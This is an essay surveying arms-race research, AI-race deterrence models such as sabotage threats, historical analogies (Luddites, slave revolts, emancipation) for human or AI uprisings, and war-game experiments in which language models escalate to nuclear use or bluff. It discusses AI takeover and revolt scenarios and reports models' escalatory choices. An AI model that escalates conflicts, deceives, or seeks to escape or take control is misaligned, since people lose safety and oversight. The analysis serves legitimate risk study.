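Much of the difference comes from the world wars. Wallace counted pairs of states, so one large war could appear many times, once for each pair of enemies. These repeated entries were not independent, and most followed arms races. Diehl removed much of the repetition and was left with 13 wars instead of 26.

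Wallace and Diehl also defined an arms race differently. Wallace estimated how fast each state's military spending was growing and multiplied the two rates. By that measure, growth of 20 per cent on one side and 5 per cent on the other (a product of 100) is more of a race than growth of 9 per cent on both (81). Diehl required both states to increase spending by at least 8 per cent a year for three years, which excludes the first pair and includes the second. His rule better fits the idea of a race, but it left him with only 12 cases, so one more war would have raised the share that ended in war from 25 to 33 per cent.

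Susan Sample revisited the debate in several studies between 1997 and 2002, using data up to 1993. She found that some of the build-ups Diehl had counted as harmless were followed within five years by a war between the same states, though not in the dispute he had examined. She also found that mutual build-ups made war between major powers more likely before the Second World War but had no clear effect afterwards. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but major powers fought few wars after 1945, so there is little evidence to test this.

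All these studies began with disputes, so they left out arms races that never led to one. Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this in 2005 by looking for arms races among long-standing rivals. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. But states that expect a war tend to arm for it, so an arms race can be a symptom of the hostility that causes a war. The evidence supports treating a race as a warning sign, especially where there is no nuclear deterrence.

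### What an AI race would add

A country that races to build AGI faces three dangers, as Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. The country may lose the race, it may provoke a war, and whoever wins may lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races had the first two dangers. The third gives rivals a common interest, because no state gains if another loses control of a superintelligence.

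AI is harder to count than battleships or missiles. Each side can judge the other's data centres and published models, but not how much an unreleased system would add in a war. Both could therefore expect to win. A cyberattack might already have disabled one side's weapons without its knowledge. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to think in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system for launching a nuclear counterstrike if the leadership was dead, as a sign that a state afraid of losing its deterrent may give a machine part of the decision.

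Rendall and colleagues doubt that either superpower would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme, and bombing the data centres of a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. They think a state would be most likely to take a similar risk if it saw that a rival's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan is another danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island.

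Smaller wars could also speed up the arms race. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, note that none of the Cold War's proxy wars became a direct war between the superpowers. They say this was partly because leaders had hours to decide and patrons could restrain the forces they backed. Autonomous weapons could weaken both safeguards, and each battlefield success gives other armies a reason to hurry. Their method estimates the direction of these effects but not their size.

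It is unclear whether a two-sided race has begun. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously trying, at least in public, to reach superintelligence first. They also point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which a state racing at full speed would be unlikely to do. Public behaviour can't rule out a secret programme. In Richardson's terms, a state reacts to the weapons it believes its rival has, even if that belief is exaggerated, as when Britain built more warships in response to the naval scare of 1909. American talk of a race might therefore lead China to start racing.

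Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to share research on keeping AI under control, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This could make a rival's AI safer without requiring inspections, but it would not reduce the fear of a rival whose AI worked perfectly.

### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even if an uncontrolled AI would be a disaster for everyone, fear of it would not restrain racing states as fear of retaliation restrains nuclear powers. In Tan's model, two states can each deploy an AI worth V at a cost of I. With probability π, the AI does what its owner wants. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that does damage D to each state, whichever of them deployed it. In the basic version, the state that comes second gets none of V.

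Deploying first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it cancels when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the catastrophe would be.

A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing. It would deploy only if V were above a higher threshold:

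V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

The same formula gives Tan's threshold for a nuclear first strike, where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal and D is the damage from retaliation. Here D does not cancel, because in the model a state that refrains from striking stays safe. The greater the damage from retaliation, the more a state would have to gain from a strike before it launched one.

Suppose I is 10, D is 1,000 and π is 0.8. A racing state will deploy once V passes 10/0.8 = 12.5, although deployment is worth its risks only above (10 + 200)/0.8 = 262.5. Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 100, deploying first is worth −130 and coming second is worth −200, so a state will race to deploy first even though both states would get zero if they waited. A worse catastrophe widens the region, since doubling D raises the upper threshold to 512.5 and leaves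 the lower one at 12.5.

The cancellation depends on the rival being certain to deploy. Suppose instead that a state thinks its rival will deploy with probability q, and that both states get zero if both wait. The state will then deploy only if V is above (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. With the same figures and V at 100, it deploys only if it thinks its rival is more than 65 per cent likely to do so. If D is 2,000, that threshold rises to 82.5 per cent. A shared catastrophe therefore does deter a state that thinks its rival might hold back, and a larger one deters it more. Tan reports a similar result from a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable if the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan answers that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while the suicide region describes a race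 already under way.

Distrust of a rival's safety standards strengthens the incentive to deploy first. If each state thinks its own AI has an 85 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 80 per cent, then with D at 1,000, deploying first seems to reduce expected damage by 50. That is five times the cost of deployment, so each state would deploy even a worthless AI to keep the other from deploying one. A non-fatal disaster that raised estimates of D would strengthen this motive.

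Tan also assumes that the winner takes everything. Within the model, giving the second state a share of the prize weakens the pressure to race, but only near-equal sharing removes it. If that share is S, the threshold for going first becomes I/((1 − 2S)π). With V at 100, the advantage of going first falls from 70 when S is zero to 30 when S is a quarter, and disappears when S is about 44 per cent. To close the region for every value of V, S would have to reach (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), which is 200/410, or 49 per cent.

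The real prize may be less lopsided than Tan assumes. An article in Lawfare argues that competition in AI has no finish line. RAND suggests that a state that lost the initial race could still pull ahead later if it coped better with the accidents and disruption that advanced AI caused. A state might also choose to follow the leader closely and copy it. But a government that wrongly believed the winner would take everything would still have Tan's reasons to hurry.

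### Whether AI would undo nuclear deterrence

A decisive victory is least plausible against a state with nuclear weapons. James Fearon, whose theory of bargaining is used throughout the case for human–machine war, argues this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. An AI-driven boom that made a rival even richer would not change that. A state could escape the threat of retaliation only with a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

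Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. If an attacker had an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, the chance that at least one would survive would be about 40 per cent. Even at 99 per cent each, it would be about 10 per cent. The defender can also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. A missile shield would not be enough, since an enemy could smuggle bombs into the country or send them by sea.

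On this view, having AGI first would matter most against states without nuclear weapons and in fights over marginal territory. Nuclear powers could still fight each other. Fearon compares a crisis between them to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome has an advantage that better weapons do not remove.

An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point takes seriously the opposite possibility, that a superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to break through cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. Fearon accepts that an AI that could control the minds of generals would defeat his argument, but he thinks it makes no sense to base policy on whatever powers the laws of physics allow. His case is strong for AI that improves existing weapons and weaker for inventions nobody has thought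 of, although any invention would still have to be built in quantity before it could disarm anyone.

The Institute for Law & AI argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that AGI endangers everyone, whoever wins, if it undermines deterrence. Fearon also worries about an intermediate case, in which AI only slightly improves the odds of a successful first strike. States would respond by building more weapons and might make them quicker to launch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident of being able to retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces. A false belief that deterrence was failing could therefore be dangerous even if deterrence still held.

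### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the fear of a decisive AI lead to stop the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls their proposal "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that sought sole control of superintelligence would have to expect its rivals to wreck the project. Those rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks on power supplies or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. To keep such attacks from growing into a general war, the paper recommends that states make these steps known in advance, build large data centres far from cities and allow some inspection.

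MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if it is attacked, while under MAIM a state threatens to strike first to stop a rival's AI project. A false alarm would therefore set off sabotage. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes an earlier proposal by Seth Baum and colleagues that is closer to nuclear deterrence. Under that proposal, states would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure, which would protect AI projects instead of stopping them.

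The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing to build superintelligence only if the sabotage is likely enough to succeed. Suppose a state would gain 100 by getting superintelligence first and lose 20 if rivals wrecked the attempt. It would do better to try unless sabotage had more than an 83 per cent chance of success. If the prize were 1,000, that threshold would rise to 98 per cent. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes rivals willing to attack, but it also makes the racing state harder to deter.

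Rivals would also need to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that watching another state's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Miles Brundage's chapter in the Perry World House volume gives some reasons. Large clusters of chips are visible and use a lot of power, but a country can rent them abroad, outsiders can't see what they are computing, and a better algorithm gets more from the same chips. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney reject the proposal in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They and David Abecassis doubt that governments would have the foresight to act in time. A state might wait too long for proof, or act on suspicion and attack a harmless project.

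Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that states will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whatever anyone proposes, because no superpower would stand by while a rival gained an insurmountable lead. They argue that MAIM makes this dangerous situation more orderly. That is a good reason to agree on limits and channels of communication, but it is not evidence that threats would work. A superpower may also stand by, as the United States did in 1964 when it decided not to attack China's bomb programme.

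Covert sabotage is the mildest step, but it may not remain available. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other interference, the regime would depend only on threats of missile attack and become dangerously unstable. A government's only options would then be to do nothing or to bomb a nuclear power.

Another critique, the forum essay *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, objects that MAIM does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This is too strong if taken literally, because every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one such equilibrium if players may choose at random. But there may be no equilibrium in which both sides hold back. In the example above, a racer facing sabotage that works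 half the time would keep racing, and its rival would keep attacking.

A threat to answer sabotage in kind might not protect the leader either. Karl Mueller writes in the Perry World House volume that a state losing the race might gladly trade its own AI programme for its rival's, as a chess player would give up a rook to take a queen. A threat strong enough to deter that state would have to go beyond AI, making it harder to believe and more likely to lead to a wider war. The leader would also struggle to retaliate if it could not tell who had attacked it.

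Mueller also argues that under MAIM, a state reassures its rivals by leaving its AI projects open to attack, but this invites attacks from anyone who wants to overtake it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making AI projects resilient, so that an attacker would gain little by striking. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Spare capacity and better defences threaten nobody directly, so they are less likely than missiles to feed a security dilemma. But they would also protect a project that was about to lose control of its AI, and rivals who could no longer stop it by sabotage would have to rely on its owner's caution.

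## Machine-breaking, slave revolts and emancipation as historical comparisons

War over AI could come from rebellion as well as from rivalry between states. The rebels might be workers who had lost their living to machines, or machines that resisted being owned. Writers who expect trouble from displaced workers often cite the machine-breakers of early nineteenth-century England, while those who expect it from the machines cite slave revolts.

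### The Luddites and the Swing rioters

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. The movement began among the stocking-makers of Nottinghamshire. Early in 1811, knitters there disabled knitting frames without breaking them by removing wires, which they left in churches and meant to return only when employers paid fair rates. When that failed, they smashed about 60 frames in one night.

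Most of these men were fighting their employers' practices, as the historian Carl Griffin explains in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*. In November 1811 one group destroyed every wide frame in a hosier's house but left the standard frames alone, because wide frames let employers use cheaper labour. Concessions could calm them. After employers agreed in March 1811 to restore earlier rates, the attacks died down within weeks, but resumed in the autumn when trade worsened.

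Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, but the attacks spread to Lancashire and Yorkshire. In Yorkshire, men who finished cloth by hand soon put most of the machines in smaller workshops out of use. Armed guards protected the machines in the large mills. After the defenders of one mill killed two attackers, the Luddites turned to attacking people. They tried to kill the mill's owner, murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall, and began raiding for weapons.

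Britain sent 12,000 troops to suppress the Luddites, according to Macmillan's *The English Luddites and Machine Breaking*, which puts the number hanged at sixty to seventy, higher than most counts. The largest group was the 17 men hanged at York in January 1813.

The Swing riots of 1830 were larger. Farm workers in southern and eastern England attacked threshing machines, which separated grain from husks and took away their main winter work. They also burned barns and haystacks, demanded higher wages and sent threatening letters signed "Swing". They broke the first machine in Kent in August, after its owner ignored a warning. A court jailed the first offenders for four days, though it could have transported them to Australia for seven years. According to Griffin, workers elsewhere took the light sentence as approval, and the riots spread.

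Counts of the riots range from 1,400 incidents in the encyclopedia entry *Swing riots* to about 3,000 in more recent data. The rioters killed nobody. Troops, volunteer cavalry and special constables ended most of the riots by December. The courts heard nearly 2,000 cases, imprisoned 644 people, transported 505 and executed 19.

Neither movement came close to civil war. Even on the highest count of hangings, the Luddite conflict killed about a hundred people, most of whom were executed. The machine-breakers wanted better terms from employers they knew, did not try to hold territory, and faced soldiers who obeyed orders. Mass unrest over machinery can evidently involve thousands of incidents in a few months and still be far from war.

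The Swing riots stopped farmers in many districts from using threshing machines until about 1840, although farmers often reversed the wage rises they had granted under pressure.

### Whether the machines caused the riots

The year 1830 also brought bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolution in France, so the machines may have been only a convenient target. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests this with data on 9,674 English and Welsh parishes, comparing records of the riots with the locations of threshing machines mentioned in newspaper advertisements and farming surveys. Riots occurred in 26.1 per cent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

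This comparison doesn't prove that machines caused riots. Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, and some other local condition may have encouraged both machine use and rioting. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which should affect where farmers used machines but have no other link to rioting. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on England's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil.

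Caprettini and Voth then used only the differences in machine numbers that soil could predict, a method called instrumental variables. They estimated that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots between 1830 and 1832, while a simple comparison of parishes gives fewer than 0.4. Areas with heavy and light soils had similar levels of unrest before 1830, which supports the assumption that soil affected unrest only through the machines.

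The evidence that machines increased unrest is stronger than the estimate of how much. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines and 0.31 riots. At 6.5 riots per machine, machines would account for 0.40 riots per parish, more than actually occurred. The margin of error runs from about 3 to 10 riots per machine, and at the low end machines would explain about 60 per cent of the unrest. The records also miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements mentioning one. If the records included one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine would account for about 0.7 riots.

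The link between machines and riots was weaker where workers could more easily find other work. In the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, it was only a third as strong as in the rest. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land on which labourers used to graze animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these results as suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups of parishes.

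Threshing had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine did the work of five people. To cause a comparable shock, AI would have to take away a large part of many people's income quickly, in places with little other work. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. Anger might be harder to act on today, because software that replaces an office worker may run in another country, whereas a labourer in 1830 could walk to the barn that held the machine. People can still attack data centres, though.

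### Why the Haitian Revolution succeeded

Machine-breaking is a comparison for civil war over machines, since the threshing machines themselves could not fight. Writers turn to slavery for comparisons with war against the machines. Salon (2025), for example, published a call for an AI liberation movement that would learn from the Haitian Revolution.

In 1791 the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, had about 500,000 enslaved people, close to nine-tenths of its population. That August they rose in the north and burned the plantations. Their opponents were already divided, with white colonists quarrelling over the French Revolution and free people of colour demanding equal rights. Spain and Britain went to war with France in 1793 and invaded the colony, and Spain armed the rebels. French officials in the colony declared slavery abolished that year, partly to win the rebels over, and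 the government in Paris extended abolition to all French colonies in 1794. Toussaint Louverture, a leading rebel general, then left the Spanish and fought for France.

Napoleon sent about 31,000 soldiers in 1802 to take back control of Saint-Domingue, and more followed. Yellow fever killed many of them, including their commander. Black officers who had submitted to the French changed sides again after hearing that France was restoring slavery on Guadeloupe. Renewed war with Britain then cut off French reinforcements, and the colony declared independence as Haiti on 1 January 1804. By common estimates, 200,000 Black people, 25,000 white colonists and tens of thousands of European soldiers had died.

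Almost every other large slave revolt failed. Roman armies destroyed Spartacus's forces in 71 BC. In Virginia in 1831, Nat Turner and his followers killed about 55 white people before militia defeated them within two days. A revolt in Jamaica at the end of that year also failed, even though enslaved people there outnumbered white people by about ten to one and as many as 60,000 of them joined it. Troops and militia crushed it within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people.

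The historian Eugene Genovese's *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979) lists conditions that favoured revolt, including a large enslaved majority, big plantations with absent owners, hunger, many people born free in Africa, rough country to hide in and a split among the masters. Jamaica had most of these, but in 1831 it lacked a divided ruling class, a foreign power willing to arm the rebels and a European war to keep troops away. David Geggus, a historian of the Haitian Revolution, has argued that revolts and plots were more common when garrisons were small.

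As with civil wars in general, grievance alone explains little about when enslaved people revolted or whether they won. If the pattern carried over to AI, an uprising would be most dangerous when humans were already fighting each other. A state at war might shelter or equip its enemy's AIs, as Spain armed the rebels of Saint-Domingue.

Egypt's sultans relied on Mamluks, slave soldiers whom they bought as boys and trained for war. When a new sultan threatened to purge their leaders in 1250, the Mamluks killed him, and they ruled Egypt until 1517. The online essay *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats this as a precedent for an AI takeover. The Mamluks didn't need to outnumber their masters or have mountains to hide in, because they were already the army. However, their masters usually freed them after training, so their rising was closer to a military coup than to a plantation revolt. The comparison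 is closer for AI systems that control a country's weapons than for those that do its office work.

### The American Civil War as a war among the free

The American Civil War began as a war among free people over others whom the law treated as property. Eleven southern states left the Union after the election of Abraham Lincoln, who opposed the spread of slavery to new territories. About 700,000 people died in the war between 1861 and 1865. The 4 million enslaved people helped decide its outcome. Hundreds of thousands fled to the Union side, and about 180,000 Black men served in its army.

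Lincoln promised the South that he would leave slavery alone where it existed, and said he would accept a constitutional amendment to guarantee this. Southern leaders did not believe the promise would last, because each new free state would leave them with less power in Congress. In bargaining theory this is a commitment problem, and it gives the side that expects to lose power a motive for preventive war.

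Slaveholders also had a great deal to lose, since by common estimates enslaved people were worth more to their owners than all the country's railways and factories combined. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that forced labour makes most people poorer but enriches a small group, which then has both the motive and the means to defend it. Companies that owned AI workers might be in the same position. But slaveholders controlled whole states, with legislatures and militias that became an army. AI companies have no legislatures or militias, and their customers are not concentrated in one region.

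A dispute over AI could come to resemble the American dispute over slavery if governments disagreed about whether AIs are persons or property. Northern states resisted returning people who had escaped from slavery, and southerners cited this as a reason for leaving the Union. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes the legal conflicts that arose when only some states and countries had abolished slavery, and warns that treating future AIs as property could reopen violent disputes over who counts as a person. If one country recognised AIs as persons and a system copied itself there from a country that did not, the first country would similarly have to decide whether to return it.

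### Whether emancipation reduced violence

Several writers propose giving AIs legal rights to make violence less likely. Salib and Goldstein support this by mentioning that countries that respect the economic rights of minorities tend to have less internal strife. This is only a correlation, and peace may also make it easier for countries to respect such rights. Emancipation gives a more direct test, because a whole population gained rights at a known date.

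The British case is the most encouraging. Large slave revolts broke out in Barbados in 1816, Demerara in 1823 and Jamaica in 1831, and the Jamaican one helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last. In 1833 Parliament passed a law that freed about 800,000 people, most of them in the Caribbean. No revolt as large as those three followed emancipation. The worst outbreak afterwards was at Morant Bay in Jamaica in 1865, when protesters killed about 20 people and the governor's forces killed more than 400 in reprisal.

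Britain's 1833 abolition law paid £20 million to the owners, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending, and nothing to the people it freed, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. The money removed the owners' reason to resist. They were also too weak to fight, because they lived in scattered colonies and relied on British troops to protect them from the people they enslaved. In the United States, Lincoln offered to pay for emancipation in the slave states that had stayed in the Union, but they refused. Windfall Trust suggests compensating AI companies with a share of what freed AIs earn. The American case suggests that owners may refuse such an offer if they think they can keep everything.

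Emancipation in Saint-Domingue led France's most dangerous enemies there to join its army within a year. The threat of re-enslavement restarted the war in 1802. Both changes fit Salib and Goldstein's view that rights keep the peace only while their holders expect them to last. In 1804, after Haiti won independence, its new ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, had several thousand of the remaining French inhabitants killed. In 1825 France sent warships to demand 150 million francs for the former owners, and Haiti agreed to pay.

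Granting rights can provoke unrest among those who gain too little and those who lose by it, even if it removes the main cause of revolt. Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Tricia Olsen found in *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?* (2015) that disturbances among Russia's former serfs rose sharply after the tsar freed them in 1861. The peasants had expected land, but the reform let landlords keep much of it. In the American South, white paramilitary groups killed Black people to stop them from voting after the Civil War.

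### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Slaveholders relied on force because they could not choose what enslaved people wanted, whereas AI developers try to choose what their systems want. *Against Safety and Alignment* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose makers designed her to want nothing more than to serve the child she belongs to. A machine like Klara would not revolt however badly people treated it, while an AI whose design failed might attack people even if they treated it well. Oppression explains much about slave revolts, but it could have little to do with whether an AI revolts.

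Freed people in the Caribbean mostly wanted land, wages and family life, which they could get peacefully. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett argues that AIs would respond to freedom in much the same way. He says an AI of roughly human ability that wanted paperclips would buy them if the law allowed it, because stealing them might get it switched off. A critic replied in the comments that people expect the unfree to rebel and the free to obey the law because they are generalising from humans, who badly want to fit in. The critic added that an AI that stood to gain from a pandemic would have reason to start one whether or not it could own property, since AIs do not get sick. Barnett answers that most goals are easier to reach by trade than by crime. That depends on how likely the AI is to be caught, and the history of emancipation offers little evidence about this.

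Yellow fever shaped the outcome of the Haitian Revolution because it killed newly arrived Europeans, while many of the rebels had some immunity. Machines would be immune to disease. They would not go hungry either, so the winter poverty behind the Swing riots has no close equivalent for them.

A revolt by AIs would differ from a slave revolt because AIs can be copied. Informers betrayed many slave plots, including Gabriel's in Virginia in 1800 and Denmark Vesey's in South Carolina in 1822. Copies of a single AI would tend to make the same choice, so perhaps none would inform, or all would. Copying also helps the owner, because a slaveholder who killed a rebel lost valuable property, while a company can delete an AI that refuses to work and run a more obedient version in its place.

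The peaceful British case is probably the least applicable to AIs, because freed people did not become a threat to British power. Planters kept most of the good land and controlled the courts and assemblies. AIs with rights might become more powerful than the government that freed them, which has not happened after any past emancipation.

The moral difference is larger still, because enslaved people were human beings whom the law wrongly classed as property. Whether any machine has experiences, and so can be wronged, is disputed. *Enslaved Minds* suggests that intelligent machines might be justified in breaking free, as human slaves were. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the comparison "powerful but perilous", because it can trivialise the achievement of human rights and blur the line between feeling and imitating feeling. Frederick Douglass, who escaped slavery in Maryland,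 wrote about it from experience, and his readers had no good reason to doubt that he had suffered. An AI trained on books like his could produce a similar plea whether or not it felt anything.

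## Experiments with AI systems in simulated wars and under threat of shutdown

There is no historical example of a machine deciding whether to fight, but researchers can put an AI system into a simulated conflict and record its choices. Most of these experiments use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some, a model leads or advises a country in a crisis, while in others it works for a company that is about to replace it.

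### The first war games with language models

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight invented countries, all governed in each game by copies of the same model. A game lasted 14 turns, each representing a day. On every turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks and disarmament to nuclear attack. They tested five models, all long since superseded, from three starting points: a world at peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. They ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 games.

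One study of simulated wars scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In games that began in peace, the average score of countries run by GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26. Only 0.2 per cent of its actions in those games were nuclear strikes, but the eight countries together took nearly 600 actions per game, so they averaged more than one strike per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Military strength rose under every model, although disarmament was an available action.

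The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. About 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes, and the reason it generated for one was "We have it! Let's use it." Training therefore seems to explain much of the other models' restraint. Rivera and colleagues point out that people can undo this training.

The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and did not mention that the world was simulated. They called the work a proof of concept and warned that the wording of their instructions probably affected the results.

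### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, gave newer models a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they meant to do, and were free to lie about it, then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

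In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached what Payne classes as battlefield nuclear use, and in 16 at least one reached the level of threatening strategic nuclear strikes. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. The models could also choose from eight concessions, but none ever did, even when losing.

The first of those figures probably overstates how often models used nuclear weapons. Payne ranked actions on a scale up to 1,000 and counted everything from 450 up as battlefield use. A threat of strategic strikes ranks at 850, so a side that only made the threat would count as having used the weapons. In one game Claude chose that threat and described it as "staying below actual nuclear use".

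The rules also rewarded escalation, so a model that kept escalating was partly just playing well. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Nuclear fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a side could still win by it.

Two of the three all-out wars were accidents. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser nuclear action, and a rule meant to imitate mistakes and confusion raised it to the maximum. The rule affected 5 to 15 per cent of nuclear-level actions and could only make them more extreme. If the chance were 10 per cent each time, a side that took ten such actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. A LessWrong essay with the mocking title *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the rule and the headlines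 about the study.

Deadlines made the largest difference to GPT-5.2. In games without one, it usually held back and lost every time it faced another model. In games that ended on a fixed turn, it always crossed the nuclear threshold and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training made it prefer restraint unless defeat is otherwise certain. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different crises, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would still have thought it far more peaceful than it was.

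Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting primed the models to behave as they did. He answers that each model played both countries and that the same setting produced very different behaviour, from GPT-5.2's caution to Gemini's sudden attacks. This is good evidence that the setting did not determine everything, but it can't show how much of the escalation common to the models came from their shared setting and rules.

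### Whether the escalation comes from the model or the game

Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, suspect that AI players escalate because of how the game is set up. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, run by AI players that could make any move they could describe. When the players set their own aims, they avoided war, even after Red received new battlefield nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

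They ran each version only a few times and say that this cannot settle the matter. Their game also differed from Payne's in two ways, since his players had a goal from the start and chose their actions from a menu. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effects of these differences. If the goal turns out to be responsible, that would not be reassuring, because a government that used AI in a crisis would give it a goal, and a misaligned AI would already have one.

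*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) suggests that models' reluctance to de-escalate may come from the texts they are trained on. Classic writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or live with defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on the public record would learn the exaggeration but not the doubts. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer it as an informed guess.

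The choice of model also affected the results in a much simpler game. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country on the last turn of a contest against an opponent without nuclear weapons. Each model chose a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 was a nuclear launch that guaranteed victory without retaliation. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, and did not mention civilians or ethics. In one version, the country was already sure to win without launching. For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which they launched anyway.

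| | English | Japanese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gemini Pro 3.1** | 53 | 13 | 100 |
| **Gemini Flash 3** | 79 | 85 | 68 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 100 | 97 | 100 |

All the models had the same goal, options and rules, so those cannot explain why one never launched nuclear weapons and another almost always did. Language also affected how willing some models were to launch. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and models reasoning in Japanese did bring up moral costs that the instructions had left out. But Gemini Pro was more willing to launch in French than in English.

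Adding one line to the prompt could change the launch rate more than changing the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to write out all its analysis in English, its launch rate on the English question rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When told to reason in Japanese, it had a launch rate of 37 per cent on the same question.

### Larger tests with less nuclear use

Models look much more restrained in the largest test so far. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In a crisis, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. Nuclear threats were more common, and nuclear threats and use together made up 8 to 23 per cent of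 answers, depending on the model.

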